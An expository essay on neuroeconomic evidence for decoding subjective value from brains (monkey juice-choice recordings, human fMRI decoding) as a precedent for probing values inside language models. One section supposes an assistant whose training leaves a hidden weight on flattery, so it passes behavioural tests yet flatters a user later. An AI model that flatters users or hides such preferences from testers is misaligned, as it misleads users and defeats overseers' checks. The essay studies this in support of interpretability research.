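# Decoding value signals from brains as a precedent for reading values from neural networks

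## What it means to read values from a brain or a neural network

Neuroeconomics is the branch of neuroscience that studies how brains choose between options of different worth. Its researchers can use activity in a few regions at the front of the brain to estimate how much an animal or person wants something, even though a choice involves many cells and no single cell stores a list of what the individual cares about. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, present a similar problem. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs improve, and no programmer enters a table of values. In both cases, the question is whether an observer can read a system's values from its internal activity when nobody wrote them down and many units share the computation.

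"Values" is used here in the narrow economic sense of how strongly a system prefers one thing to another. Honesty counts as a value in this sense only to the extent that the system will give up something else for it.

### Value as a number inferred from choices

Subjective value is a number for how much an agent wants an option, and researchers infer it from the agent's choices. Suppose a woman chooses between one mango and some number of biscuits. She picks the mango over one or two biscuits, picks four biscuits over the mango, and picks each option about half the time when offered three biscuits. Three biscuits is her indifference point, which gives the exchange rate V(mango) = 3 × V(biscuit), assuming that each additional biscuit adds the same value. Often each one adds less than the last, and the researcher then has to fit a curve. The unit is arbitrary, so scoring a biscuit 1 and a mango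 3 describes the same choices as scoring them 10 and 30.

Suppose someone values a mango at three biscuits and a pear at two. We can then predict, without having observed the choice, that she should be indifferent between two mangoes and three pears, because both bundles are worth six biscuits. When such predictions hold across very different goods, a single scale summarises all the choices. Researchers call this scale a common currency.

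We can summarise an agent's choices well and still learn little about the mechanism that produced them. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) separates two claims that people often confuse. The first, called as-if utility or an axiomatic common currency, is that the agent behaves as if it were maximising a utility function. In economics, such a function exists if the agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, but the theory doesn't specify what produced the behaviour. The second claim is that the system has a mechanistic common currency, a value signal inside it that helps to cause its choices.

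Two examples from Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, show the difference between representing values and only behaving as if one did. A conventional chess program generates possible future positions, stores a number for each in the computer's memory, and uses those numbers to choose its move. The giant sea slug eats nearly any animal matter it runs into, including other slugs' eggs, but it does not eat its own eggs while laying them, because egg-laying releases a hormone that inhibits movement of the mouth. An observer could describe the slug as valuing its offspring above a meal, but a search of its nervous system for the value of an egg would fail, however good the instruments.

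Spurrett requires an internal currency to have states that carry information about what the options are worth, and a choosing process that uses this information. Recording alone can show only that the information is present. Showing that the system uses it generally requires interfering with the signal and seeing whether the choices change.

### How researchers look inside

The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) lies above the eye sockets, and the activity of many of its neurons varies with the value of options. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobe and overlaps the inner part of the OFC. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (Stott and Redish, 2015) points out that some papers use the two names for the same thing. In human brain scans, value signals appear most often in the vmPFC and in the ventral striatum, a deeper region that receives dense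 input from the dopamine system.

To record from single neurons, an experimenter places a thin electrode beside a cell and counts its electrical impulses. This gives precise timing but samples very few cells, and it requires surgery, so most of the data come from animals. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery. The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow nearby neural activity with a delay of a few seconds. It gives one reading for each block of tissue a few millimetres across, so each reading averages over a very large number of cells.

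With either kind of data, the researcher can fit a decoder, a simple model that predicts a quantity from recorded activity. The usual choice is a weighted sum:

estimated value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Each x is the activity of one cell or one block of tissue. The researcher chooses the weights w and the constant b to match the subjective values on some trials, then checks the formula on trials not used for fitting.

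Researchers use similar tools on language models. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input, and a probe is a decoder applied to activations instead of cells. Steering is the corresponding intervention. The experimenter adds a chosen direction v, at some strength c, to the list of activations h, which gives h + cv, and checks whether the model's behavior changes.

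Artificial networks are much easier to record from and experiment on than brains. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) note that AI researchers can read every weight and activation without noise and feed the network any input they like. When the roadmap appeared, neuroscientists had near-complete single-neuron recordings only for a small worm and the zebrafish. But neurons with similar tuning often sit together in the brain, which probably explains part of why a method as coarse as fMRI can detect value at all.

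### The argument from precedent

The success with brains suggests an argument about AI:

1. Brains compute choices in a distributed way and keep no written list of values.
2. Simple decoders still recover subjective value from brain activity.
3. Artificial neural networks also compute in a distributed way.
4. So simple probes may recover the values of artificial networks.

Surveys of where value signals appear are relevant to premise 1. Brain scans of people test premise 2, as do recordings from monkeys, which show that some OFC cells track the value of a juice on offer. Premise 3 needs no experiment because it follows from how engineers build the networks. Experiments on language models test the conclusion directly, so where they exist, they should count for more than the analogy.

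Premise 1 seems well supported, since Stott and Redish describe value-related activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the ventral striatum, areas that combine sensation with movement, and even the primary visual cortex. They doubt that these are copies of one signal, because the representations differ in small but consistent ways. In some areas, value may only strengthen or weaken another signal. For example, a cell that detects a target may fire more when the target is worth more. The brain may also contain several decision-making systems that each compute value differently. If so, an option may have no single value to read, and different regions could represent different values for it.

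Premise 2 is weaker than it sounds, since a decoder can find a quantity that the brain does not use for the task. Stott and Redish give the example of the hippocampus, whose cells track an animal's location even in tasks the animal can perform without an intact hippocampus. The same problem can arise with value itself. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* discusses a rule of thumb in which people choose based only on the attribute that varies most across the options. Someone who follows this rule never places the options on a common scale, but the rule's predictions mimic those of a standard utility model, so brain activity can still correlate with subjective value. The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv go further and hold that brains do not compute economic value by default.

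The brain results are a good answer to the objection that values spread over millions of units are unreadable in principle. They give much less reason to think that a particular network contains a value signal. Being distributed is not enough to show that it does, since the sea slug's nervous system is distributed too.

It helps to ask separately whether a researcher can decode the signal, whether the system uses it to choose, whether the reading still holds in a new context with other options, and whether the signal could reveal a value that choices do not show. Brain research helps least with the last question, because its decoders are trained on choices. An experimenter who fits a decoder to the woman's choices between mangoes and biscuits has, at first, only recovered what those choices already showed.

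### What testing can miss

The main reason to read values from an AI system is to find hidden ones. Suppose developers want an assistant to value accuracy and give no weight to flattery, but training leaves it giving flattery a little weight. A user asks for its opinion on a weak business plan. Under the intended values, the honest reply scores 10 and the flattering reply scores 4. Under the actual values, the honest reply still scores 10, but the flattering reply scores 7. The assistant gives the honest reply either way, so a tester who checks replies finds nothing wrong. In a later case, the honest reply scores only 6 and the flattering reply still scores 7, so the assistant flatters the user.

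A tester could catch this from choices alone by finding the indifference point between accuracy and flattery, but only if they thought to test for flattery. Mineault and colleagues argue more generally that behavioural checks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) cover only the problems that human checkers think of, whereas knowledge of a model's internals might expose faults that are hard to elicit. In the example, a tester who read a 7 where there should have been a 4 would find the flaw before it changed any reply.

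All this assumes that the 7 exists somewhere inside the assistant. It might not.

### Signals for learning and signals for choosing

A system can use a value signal when it learns or when it chooses, and Sripada argues that much of the dispute over value in the brain comes from overlooking this difference. The difference is clearest in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent improves through trial and error, guided by reward.

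In temporal-difference learning, the agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the total future reward to expect from each situation s. After every step it computes a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. If δ is positive, things went better than expected, and the agent raises V(s) a little. To choose between options, the agent compares its value estimates for them, so a decoder could in principle find the value signal at the moment of decision.

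Policy-gradient methods instead directly adjust the agent's policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, in this case by giving each action a probability. The agent acts for a while, adds up the reward, and raises or lowers the probabilities of its actions according to the total. These totals serve as a common currency, since they put food and safety on one scale, but only during learning. Afterwards the agent uses only the probabilities to choose its actions.

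Sripada concludes that every reinforcement learning algorithm uses a common currency, though some use it only in the learning phase. That seems right as a claim about the algorithms. Sripada also holds that a finished policy conveys information about value, because it specifies which actions maximise value. But this helps little with reading values. The best policy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time whether a win earns a penny or a fortune, so the probabilities don't indicate how much a win is worth.

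So trainers can use a value signal throughout training and still end up with a system that contains none when it acts. A network might also come to estimate value internally because doing so helps it act well. The training method does not determine which of these happens.

### Proposals that link brain valuation to AI alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The 2024 roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, written before the language-model experiments of 2025 and 2026, connects it to neuroscience in two proposals. One is to work out the brain's reward functions and build the desirable ones into AI. Dopamine neurons fire roughly in line with the prediction error δ, so rearranging the equation above gives the reward: r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′). If an animal expected 5 units of reward, moved to a situation worth 3, and showed a prediction error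 of +1, then with γ = 1 the step itself brought a reward of 3. This is harder in practice because dopamine signals differ from cell to cell, depend on the animal's internal state and change over time. Rewards also have many components, fade as needs are met (water is not very rewarding to someone who has just drunk), and shift over a lifetime. Mineault and colleagues consider the approach promising but caution that current data may not be enough to identify a single correct reward function.

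The paper's other proposal, on interpretability, is to use neuroscientists' methods to understand artificial networks. Reading an AI's values the way neuroscientists read an animal's combines the two, applying the interpretability proposal's methods to the subject of the reward proposal.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which he roughly estimates is 96% of the brain, includes the cortex and the striatum and learns from scratch during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and supplies the rewards. It has no concept of "colleague" or "debt", so the theory has to explain how people come to care about such things. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors learn to predict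 what the steering subsystem is about to do. One of them predicts how rewarding a thought is overall. If he is right, these circuits are an obvious target for a decoder, but the details of the theory are far from validated, according to the essay.

Byrnes does not recommend decoding the adult cortex, though. In the roadmap's account of the theory, the learned part of an adult brain is too complex to understand directly, so researchers should study the innate drives and learning algorithms that shaped it. The OFC and vmPFC belong to that learned part, so experiments that decode value from them are some evidence against this pessimism, at least for one simple quantity.

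In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, the neuroscientists Chen and Macosko (2026) use Byrnes's division to explain a pattern in atlases of the mouse brain. Deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types, while the cortex repeats a fairly small set many times. This fits a brain with many specialised innate drives and one large general-purpose learner. The support is indirect, since a count of cell types does not show what the cells compute. It is also not fully independent, because Byrnes helped with the paper.

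Beren Millidge, another researcher who works between neuroscience and alignment, claims that humans do not maximise a utility function. On Millidge's openly speculative account, human values are mostly concepts absorbed from language and culture. The brain attaches good or bad associations to these concepts, and the associations spread to related ones, so a person who likes one political position comes to like others that usually appear with it. People act on these values through habits of thought, which can persist after the underlying concepts have changed. Millidge argues that a model trained on human text should form similar concepts, and that the open question is whether further training makes the model act on them. A probe that finds "honesty" marked as good inside a language model may therefore have detected only the model's knowledge of what people approve of.

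Byrnes's picture also implies a difference between brains and language models that matters for the argument from precedent. A brain contains its own reward circuits, and they run for life. For language models, Chen and Macosko describe the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model learns to predict which outputs people prefer. Developers use its scores to adjust a network that has already done most of its learning. The scores come from outside the network, and it can answer users without them. Perhaps decoders work on brains because an animal must keep weighing hunger against thirst and danger, which a language model never has to do.

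The contrast is less sharp for the cortex alone. Its rewards also come from outside, from the hypothalamus and brainstem, and Byrnes thinks it starts life with no values. If so, a general-purpose learner acquired the value signals that neuroscientists decode from the OFC, and it did so under an external reward, which is fairly close to a language model's situation. But the cortex keeps receiving reward signals for as long as the animal lives, while a language model stops receiving them when its training ends.

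## Monkeys choosing between juices: value signals in single neurons

Much of the evidence that single neurons track subjective value comes from monkeys choosing between fruit juices. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad, neurobiologists at Harvard Medical School, published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2006. They recorded 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) of two monkeys, a few cells at a time, while the animals chose between two juices in varying amounts.

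### The exchange rate between two juices

On each trial, the monkey looked at the center of a screen while an offer appeared on each side, such as one drop of grape juice on the left and three drops of apple juice on the right. The monkey chose an offer by moving its eyes to it. The experimenters kept changing the amounts and swapping the sides.

The exchange rate comes from the monkey's indifference point, as with the mango and the biscuits. The monkey switches from grape to apple gradually as the amount of apple grows, so the experimenters fit an S-shaped curve to its choices. One common form is:

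P(apple) = 1 / (1 + (ρg/a)^η)

Here g and a are the numbers of drops of grape and apple on offer. The exchange rate ρ is in drops of apple per drop of grape, and η measures how sharply the monkey's choices switch around the indifference point. If ρ = 2 and η = 4, the monkey chooses one drop of apple over one drop of grape 6% of the time, two drops 50%, three drops 84% and four drops 94%. A more erratic monkey would have a lower η but could have the same ρ.

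With ρ = 2, three drops of grape juice are worth six drops of apple juice, assuming value is proportional to volume, which is reasonable for a few drops.

### Three groups of cells

To connect this scale to the brain, the experimenters counted each cell's impulses in a fixed part of the trial, such as the moments just after the offers appeared, and averaged the counts over trials with the same offer. They then checked which quantity best predicted those averages. For each candidate, this means fitting a straight line:

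firing rate = baseline + slope × candidate variable

The best candidate is the one whose line explains the most variation in firing. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) report in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* that three variables explained the activity of the OFC cells significantly better than many other variables, including the sum of the two values and the difference between them.

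Offer value cells track the value of one particular juice on offer, whether or not the monkey takes it. Chosen value cells track the value of whichever juice the monkey takes. Chosen juice cells (called taste cells in the early papers) signal only which juice it took. The table below covers five offers for the monkey with ρ = 2, with all values in drops of apple juice.

| Offer | Monkey takes | Offer value, apple | Offer value, grape | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
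|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape, 1 apple | 1 grape | 1 | 2 | 2 | grape |
| 1 grape, 4 apple | 4 apple | 4 | 2 | 4 | apple |
| 2 grape, 1 apple | 2 grape | 1 | 4 | 4 | grape |
| 2 grape, 6 apple | 6 apple | 6 | 4 | 6 | apple |
| 3 grape, 2 apple | 3 grape | 2 | 6 | 6 | grape |

A chosen value cell that fired 4 times a second plus 3 more for each unit of value would fire 16 times a second on both the second and the third offer, although the monkey gets four drops of juice in one case and two in the other. A cell that tracked volume or flavour would fire at different rates on the two offers. An apple offer value cell with a baseline of 5 and a slope of 2 would fire 13 times a second on the second offer and 7 on the third. Some real cells have negative slopes and fire less as value rises. A decoder can handle these cells by giving them negative weights.

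The groups differ in how much an observer could learn from them. When the monkey chooses grape juice, an apple offer value cell still indicates how much the monkey wanted the apple juice, while a chosen value cell does not. Recording from the offer value cell therefore gives information that the choice on that trial doesn't. But that value isn't hidden, because the monkey's other choices had already revealed it.

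*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* argues that the three groups cover both the input and the output of a decision, as one would expect if the OFC compares values. It also reports that weak electrical stimulation of the OFC disrupts the comparison.

Sorting cells this way assumes that each one encodes a single variable, but many may encode a mixture. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, which reanalysed recordings from mice. Their earlier work had found different decision variables in different layers of the OFC, and the reanalysis showed that this finding did not depend on giving each cell one label. A decoder doesn't need the labels either, since it can combine cells that encode mixtures.

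### Goods, places and species

An apple offer value cell responds the same way whether the apple juice is on the left or the right, and a chosen value cell's response does not depend on which way the monkey must move its eyes to get the juice. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude that the OFC represents the value of goods, not of places or actions. This matters for decoding because it rules out one simple explanation, that the cells were preparing an eye movement and only seemed to track value because monkeys move their eyes towards things they want.

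The result does not carry over to every species. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, gave mice a version of the juice task. The mice traded off juices much as monkeys do, and their OFC contained similar groups of cells, but these cells encoded value by location. For example, a cell might track the value of whichever juice was on the left. An experimenter who looked only for cells tied to a particular juice could have missed the value signal.

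Some evidence suggests that the monkey signal covers more than juice. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe an experiment in which male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of female hindquarters, and OFC activity followed the subjective value implied by that trade. In other recordings, some OFC cells combined the amount of juice with the delay before it arrived or with the effort of getting it. A common currency is supposed to handle trade-offs like these, although each experiment compared only a few things at a time.

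### The same juice with a different alternative

In a 2008 paper, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad tested whether a cell's response to a juice depends on the alternative. They offered three juices, two at a time. Many cells that tracked the value of one juice responded to it the same way whichever of the other two was offered with it. The researchers called this menu invariance. Harvard's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains the idea with a restaurant menu. A menu-invariant neuron would respond the same way to steak whether the other dish was salmon or lobster.

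Menu invariance matters because choices based on menu-invariant values must be transitive, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If a monkey assigns A, B and C fixed values of 6, 4 and 3 and takes the higher number, it will choose A over C. To choose C over A while still choosing A over B and B over C, it would need a value for A that changes with the alternative, perhaps 6 next to B but only 2 next to C. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest that menu invariance may explain why the choices of people and animals are usually transitive.

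Transitive choices can't establish that the values in the brain are stable. If the brain halved both values whenever C was on the menu, the monkey would make the same choices, so researchers needed recordings to find out. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also note that people make intransitive choices in some carefully designed experiments, so there must be conditions under which either the values shift with the menu or something else drives the choice.

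Because of menu invariance, a decoder fitted to apple-versus-grape trials has a fair chance of working on apple-versus-water trials. This is useful, but the change of context is modest. The same cells rescale their firing when the range of values on offer changes, and Tremblay and Schultz had reported in 1999 that OFC responses to a reward seemed to depend on what else was available.

### Reading one decision as it happens

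All of these findings come from averages over many trials. A cell that fires 10 times a second produces about two impulses in a fifth of a second, but by chance it will often produce one or three, so a single short recording from one cell is weak evidence about value. If the errors are independent, averaging 50 trials cuts the random error by a factor of about seven (the square root of 50).

But averaging across trials hides the differences between them. Suppose a monkey is choosing between options worth 2 and 4, and the activity represents one option at a time. If the activity represents the 2 first in half the trials and the 4 first in the other half, the average value at the start is 3, even though no single trial had that value.

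Recording many cells at once reduces the need to average over trials, because the decoder's weighted sum cancels much of the noise within a single trial. Fifty equally informative cells with independent noise would give about as precise an estimate from one trial as one such cell would give from 50 trials. Neighbouring cells in a real brain share some of their noise, so the gain is smaller.

Erin Rich and Joni Wallis used this method in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex* (2016). Their monkeys had learned that different pictures stood for rewards of different values. Rich and Wallis trained a decoder on trials that showed only one picture, so the value under consideration was known. They then applied it, moment by moment, to trials on which the monkey chose between two pictures. The readout alternated between states that matched the values of the two options. The monkey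 took longer to decide when the readout kept switching than when it settled on one option.

The link with decision time is more convincing than decoding accuracy alone, because the decoder wasn't fitted to decision times. It suggests that the readout followed something about how the monkey deliberated, but doesn't prove that the alternation produced the decision. OFC activity could have followed shifts of attention that began elsewhere. Some critics also doubt that such decoders read value at all, since they may only detect which option the animal is thinking about.

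### Value signals across the brain

Value signals are widespread in the brain, as Stott and Redish's survey indicated, so finding one in the OFC is weaker evidence about what the OFC does than it would be if only the OFC carried them. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* lists a dozen papers that report cells representing the values of offered or chosen goods in various brain regions. Recordings from the monkey amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, showed the same three groups of cells as the OFC, although only about a third of the amygdala cells responded to the juice task.

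*Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* (2024) reports that cells in the monkey gustatory cortex, which processes taste, represented the flavour, quantity and subjective value of the juice the monkey chose. A signal about the chosen juice alone is unlikely to be the input to the choice, because the monkey would also need a value for the other juice.

The ventral striatum looks more like the frontal cortex. *Signatures of Value Comparison in Ventral Striatum Neurons* (2015) compared its neurons with those in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex while monkeys chose between risky options. It found five major response patterns in both areas, including signals for the value of an offer and for the difference between two values.

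*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes a similar comparison in rats. The task affected the firing of 1,157 of 1,329 OFC cells (87%) and 524 of 656 cells (80%) in the dorsomedial striatum, a neighbouring part of the same deep structure. These counts include cells whose firing related to any part of the task, such as the side the rat chose. Responses in the two areas were very similar. One difference was that OFC cells followed the subjective value of a reward more strongly than its physical size, while cells in the striatum did not.

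Value signals are similarly widespread in people. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* reports on epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains who bid on snacks in an auction. Activity rose with subjective value at many sites in the cortex, including the OFC, and below it.

Hattori and Komiyama (2021), in *Context-dependent persistency as a coding mechanism*, looked for value in six areas of the mouse cortex. Two were association areas, which combine many kinds of information, two helped to plan movements, and two were the primary areas for vision and touch. The mice chose between a left and a right spout, each of which gave a reward with some probability. The probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning, so the mice had to keep learning from recent results. Hattori and Komiyama fitted a reinforcement learning model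 to each animal's choices, which gave an estimated value for each side, Q(left) and Q(right). They then tested whether each cell's activity varied with the difference:

ΔQ = Q(left) − Q(right)

They found cells that tracked ΔQ in all six areas, with the largest share in the retrosplenial cortex, an association area towards the back of the brain. These counts need to be compared with chance, because about 5% of cells unrelated to value should pass the statistical test anyway. The actual false positive rate can be higher when value and firing both drift slowly over a session, since two unrelated drifts often correlate.

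The areas differed more in how steadily they carried the signal. In the retrosplenial cortex, cells that tracked ΔQ at one moment kept tracking it throughout that trial and into later trials. In the other five areas the code was unstable, so a decoder fitted at one moment might fail a second later. The signal became steadier with training in three of the four areas that Hattori and Komiyama followed from early training.

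They also trained nine other mice on a simpler task, in which the reward was always on the side opposite the mouse's last choice. They recorded 24,536 cells in four areas and measured how steadily the cells carried the mouse's previous choice. In all four areas, the signal was less steady than in the value task, which required the mice to remember results from several trials back.

When Hattori and Komiyama separated the cells' activity into components, they also found that most of the variation carried no information about value. A weighted sum of the activity could still pick out value because, in the retrosplenial cortex, the other activity varied in directions that didn't affect the sum.

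In the same paper, Hattori and Komiyama trained recurrent artificial networks, which feed their own earlier activity back in as input, on a task like that of the mice. These networks also developed a steady value signal, although nobody had built one in. So reinforcement learning can produce a readable value signal in an artificial network. This task strongly favors such a signal because good choices depend on a running summary of past rewards. Other tasks might not require that summary.

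### Easy to decode, hard to interpret

A decoder needs only a correlation, so if value information reaches most of the cortex, an experimenter who records enough cells can decode it from most of the cortex. Decoding value from one area is then weak evidence of what that area does. The touch area in Hattori and Komiyama's mice might use value to sharpen sensation, or it might not use it at all. In their simulations, value information could spread from an area that holds it steadily to other areas, through connections unrelated to value, and be decoded there. They also point out that disturbing one brain area usually affects only some of the behaviours related to the information that area carries.

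Even a value signal that a region uses may have little to do with choosing. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that subjective value can also guide attention, emotional responses and learning. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Padoa-Schioppa and Conen propose that decisions between goods take place in the OFC, while value signals elsewhere inform other mental functions. That would explain why value signals appear in many regions even if not all of them take part in the decision, but recordings alone can't confirm it.

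The largest survey of this kind is *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, published by the International Brain Laboratory in 2025. Twelve laboratories recorded 621,733 neurons across 279 brain areas in 139 mice performing the same decision-making task. Responses to receiving and consuming the reward were widespread, and activity related to an upcoming movement appeared almost everywhere. A decoder could therefore find something related to reward in many parts of the brain. The map does not show that subjective value is represented across the whole brain, because a response to a reward that has already arrived is not an estimate of what an option is worth.

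Movement makes these signals harder to interpret. A mouse that gets a reward licks, and a mouse that expects one may shift its posture or move its whiskers. In *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025) used video of mice to predict the activity of more than 50,000 neurons, and found that movement signals differed between areas and were stronger in areas closer to the muscles. If excited mice move differently, a decoder could predict value quite well from cells that respond only to the movement. Hattori and Komiyama reduced this risk by analysing a period in which the mice had to hold back from licking, but the mice could still make other small movements.

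## Brain scans of people choosing between food, money and goods

Most of the human evidence on value signals comes from fMRI. People in a scanner can consider snacks, books and bets in one session, which is a stronger test of the common currency idea than choices between two fruit juices.

### One area, three kinds of goods

Chib, Rangel and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods*, scanned people while they made real purchase decisions about food, non-food goods and monetary gambles. In all three categories, activity in the same area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) rose with the value that a person placed on an item.

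In *Overlapping Responses for the Expectation of Juice and Money Rewards*, Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2010) had people choose actions that could win or lose them money, or bring them apple juice or an unpleasant salty taste. The vmPFC areas that tracked the expected value of money only partly overlapped with those that tracked the expected value of juice.

Overlap of this kind doesn't prove that the brain uses one code for different goods. The same patch of cortex could contain one group of cells that responds to the value of snacks and another that responds to the value of cash prizes.

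| Item | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull snack | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tempting snack | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Small prize | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large prize | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Nothing in the patch puts snacks and prizes on one scale, but the average rises from 2 to 3 for both, so a researcher who looks only at the average would conclude that the patch tracks value in general. A decoder with access to both groups would reveal the mistake. If we train it on snacks, it puts all its weight on group A and then rates the large prize no higher than the small one.

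### Training on one category and testing on another

Daniel McNamee, Antonio Rangel and John O'Doherty ran this test in 2013 on usable scans from 13 people. The participants bid for 120 items: 40 snacks, 40 sums of money, and 40 consumer goods such as DVDs and books, which the researchers called trinkets. A winning bid bought an 80% chance of getting the item, so a sum of money wasn't simply worth its face value.

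Participants could bid any whole number of euros from 0 to 4. For one trial in each category, the experimenters later drew a random price from the same range. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the random price, not their own bid. This made it best for participants to bid what the item was worth to them. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a chocolate bar is worth €2. If she bids €4, she may pay €3 or €4 for it, and if she bids nothing, she can't buy it when the price is €1.

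The decoder classified items as high-value or low-value. People bid less for food (€1.47 on average) than for money (€1.91) or trinkets (€1.97), so a decoder could have beaten chance by recognising food and labelling it low-value. To prevent this, the researchers split each category at its own midpoint for each person, so that about half the snacks counted as high-value. They also subtracted the overall rise in activity with value that earlier studies had found, so the decoder had to use the pattern across neighbouring blocks of tissue.

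For each block, the decoder estimated the typical activity, and its spread, for high-value and low-value items. It then labelled a new item "high" if

p(x₁ | high) × … × p(xₙ | high) > p(x₁ | low) × … × p(xₙ | low)

where each x is the activity of one block in a small sphere of tissue. The researchers moved this sphere through the vmPFC to find out where decoding worked, always testing on a scanning session that they had not used for training.

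The researchers trained decoders on one category (food, money or trinkets) and tested them on another, covering all six combinations. In a region on the inner wall of the frontal lobe, above the orbital surface, all six did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Lower down, in the medial orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), a decoder trained on food worked only for food towards the back, and one trained on trinkets worked only for trinkets further forward. The researchers found no area specific to money, perhaps because money has no taste or other sensory quality to evaluate, or just because the screen displayed the amount.

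The transfer between categories is good evidence for a shared code, though the sample is small. The decoder might have picked up movement rather than value, because a zero bid required no button press. When the researchers left out zero bids, the shared signal was significant only at a looser statistical threshold. But they also found it in earlier data from Chib and colleagues, where every trial required a button press.

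The evidence for codes specific to food or trinkets is weaker because it relies on a null result. The researchers called an area food-specific if a decoder worked on food but did not reach significance across categories. With 13 people, a weak shared code could also fail to reach significance. The earlier data gives the finding some support, since it showed the same arrangement, with food behind and trinkets in front.

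Even a successful transfer can't show how single cells respond. The pattern would also transfer if each cell responded only to food or only to money, as long as every block of tissue held the two kinds of cell in the same proportions.

A brain could have good reason to keep both kinds of code. How much someone wants salted peanuts depends on whether they are thirsty, so the brain has to combine the qualities of the food with the state of the body before it can compare peanuts with a book. McNamee and colleagues suggest that the specific values in the medial OFC feed into the general values in the area above it. If so, a decoder fitted to the medial OFC instead of the area above it could be accurate for snacks but useless for books.

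A later experiment changed the way people received the information. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, scanned 26 people who chose between a certain 10 shekels and a lottery. On some trials they read the lottery's odds and prize, and on others they heard them. For each person, the researchers estimated

subjective value = p × xᵅ

where p is the chance of winning, x is the prize and α measures the person's attitude to risk. A cautious person has an α below 1. With α = 0.7, the certain 10 shekels are worth 5.0, and a 30% chance of 35 shekels is worth only 3.6, so she turns the lottery down even though it pays 10.5 on average. She accepts a 45% chance of 50 shekels, which is worth 7.0.

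A decoder trained on vmPFC activity from when people saw lotteries could also read the value of lotteries they heard, and vice versa. So the vmPFC signal isn't tied to how the words look on the screen. Visual and auditory areas also carried value signals, but each only for lotteries presented in its own sense.

Shuster and Levy started with 43 people and dropped eight because their choices looked random or their attitude to risk shifted between sessions. That is sensible if the aim is to find the neural counterpart of a stable value. But it means that the decoding analysis left out the people whose choices fit a single scale worst, for whom a common currency is most in doubt.

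Another objection to transfer between categories is that better rewards are also more important and get more attention. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that the main decoding studies used only rewards, so their decoders may have detected this importance, called saliency, instead of value. Punishments separate the two, since losing €10 matters about as much as winning €10 but has the opposite value. The paper's experiment included punishments and still found value in patterns of activity after controlling for saliency. The experiment with apple juice and salt also supports this finding, although it compared only overall activity.

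### The case for a common currency

In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) argued from results like these that a few brain areas appear to represent value on a common scale. Their meta-analysis pointed mainly to part of the vmPFC and OFC. They suggested that this could give economists a way to measure preferences.

In 2013, Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable published a meta-analysis of 206 fMRI studies. Activity in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum rose with value both when people were deciding and when they received an outcome, for money as well as for rewards such as food. In some other regions, including part of the insula, activity was higher for both good and bad outcomes, which looks more like a signal of saliency, or how much an outcome matters, than of value.

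A meta-analysis of this kind combines the locations that earlier papers reported. It can show that value signals repeatedly appear in the same place, but not that food and money produce the same pattern of activity there. If journals favor positive results, the meta-analysis will also share that bias.

The newer study *Can we have a second helping?* repeated an experiment on self-control in food choice, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. Activity in the vmPFC again followed the value that people placed on foods, both in those who exercised self-control and in those who did not.

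*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* is sceptical of a common currency, but it describes a result that is harder to explain by overlap alone. When people traded money against the chance to see attractive faces, activity in the back part of the vmPFC and OFC tracked the exchange rate between money and faces.

These findings are correlational. Human evidence that the signal helps cause choices comes mainly from patients with vmPFC damage, who can be indecisive and make poor economic decisions, according to *Economic and social values in the brain*.

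### Predicting choices from a scan

In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew what each person wanted and looked for brain activity that corresponded to it. A scan would be more useful if it could predict choices the researchers had not yet observed.

In *Neural predictors of purchases* (2007), Brian Knutson and colleagues scanned people as they saw a product, then its price, and decided whether to buy it. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, rose when people liked the product. When the price was too high, activity rose in the insula and fell in the medial prefrontal cortex. Each of these three signals helped predict whether people bought the product, even after the researchers accounted for the participants' own reports.

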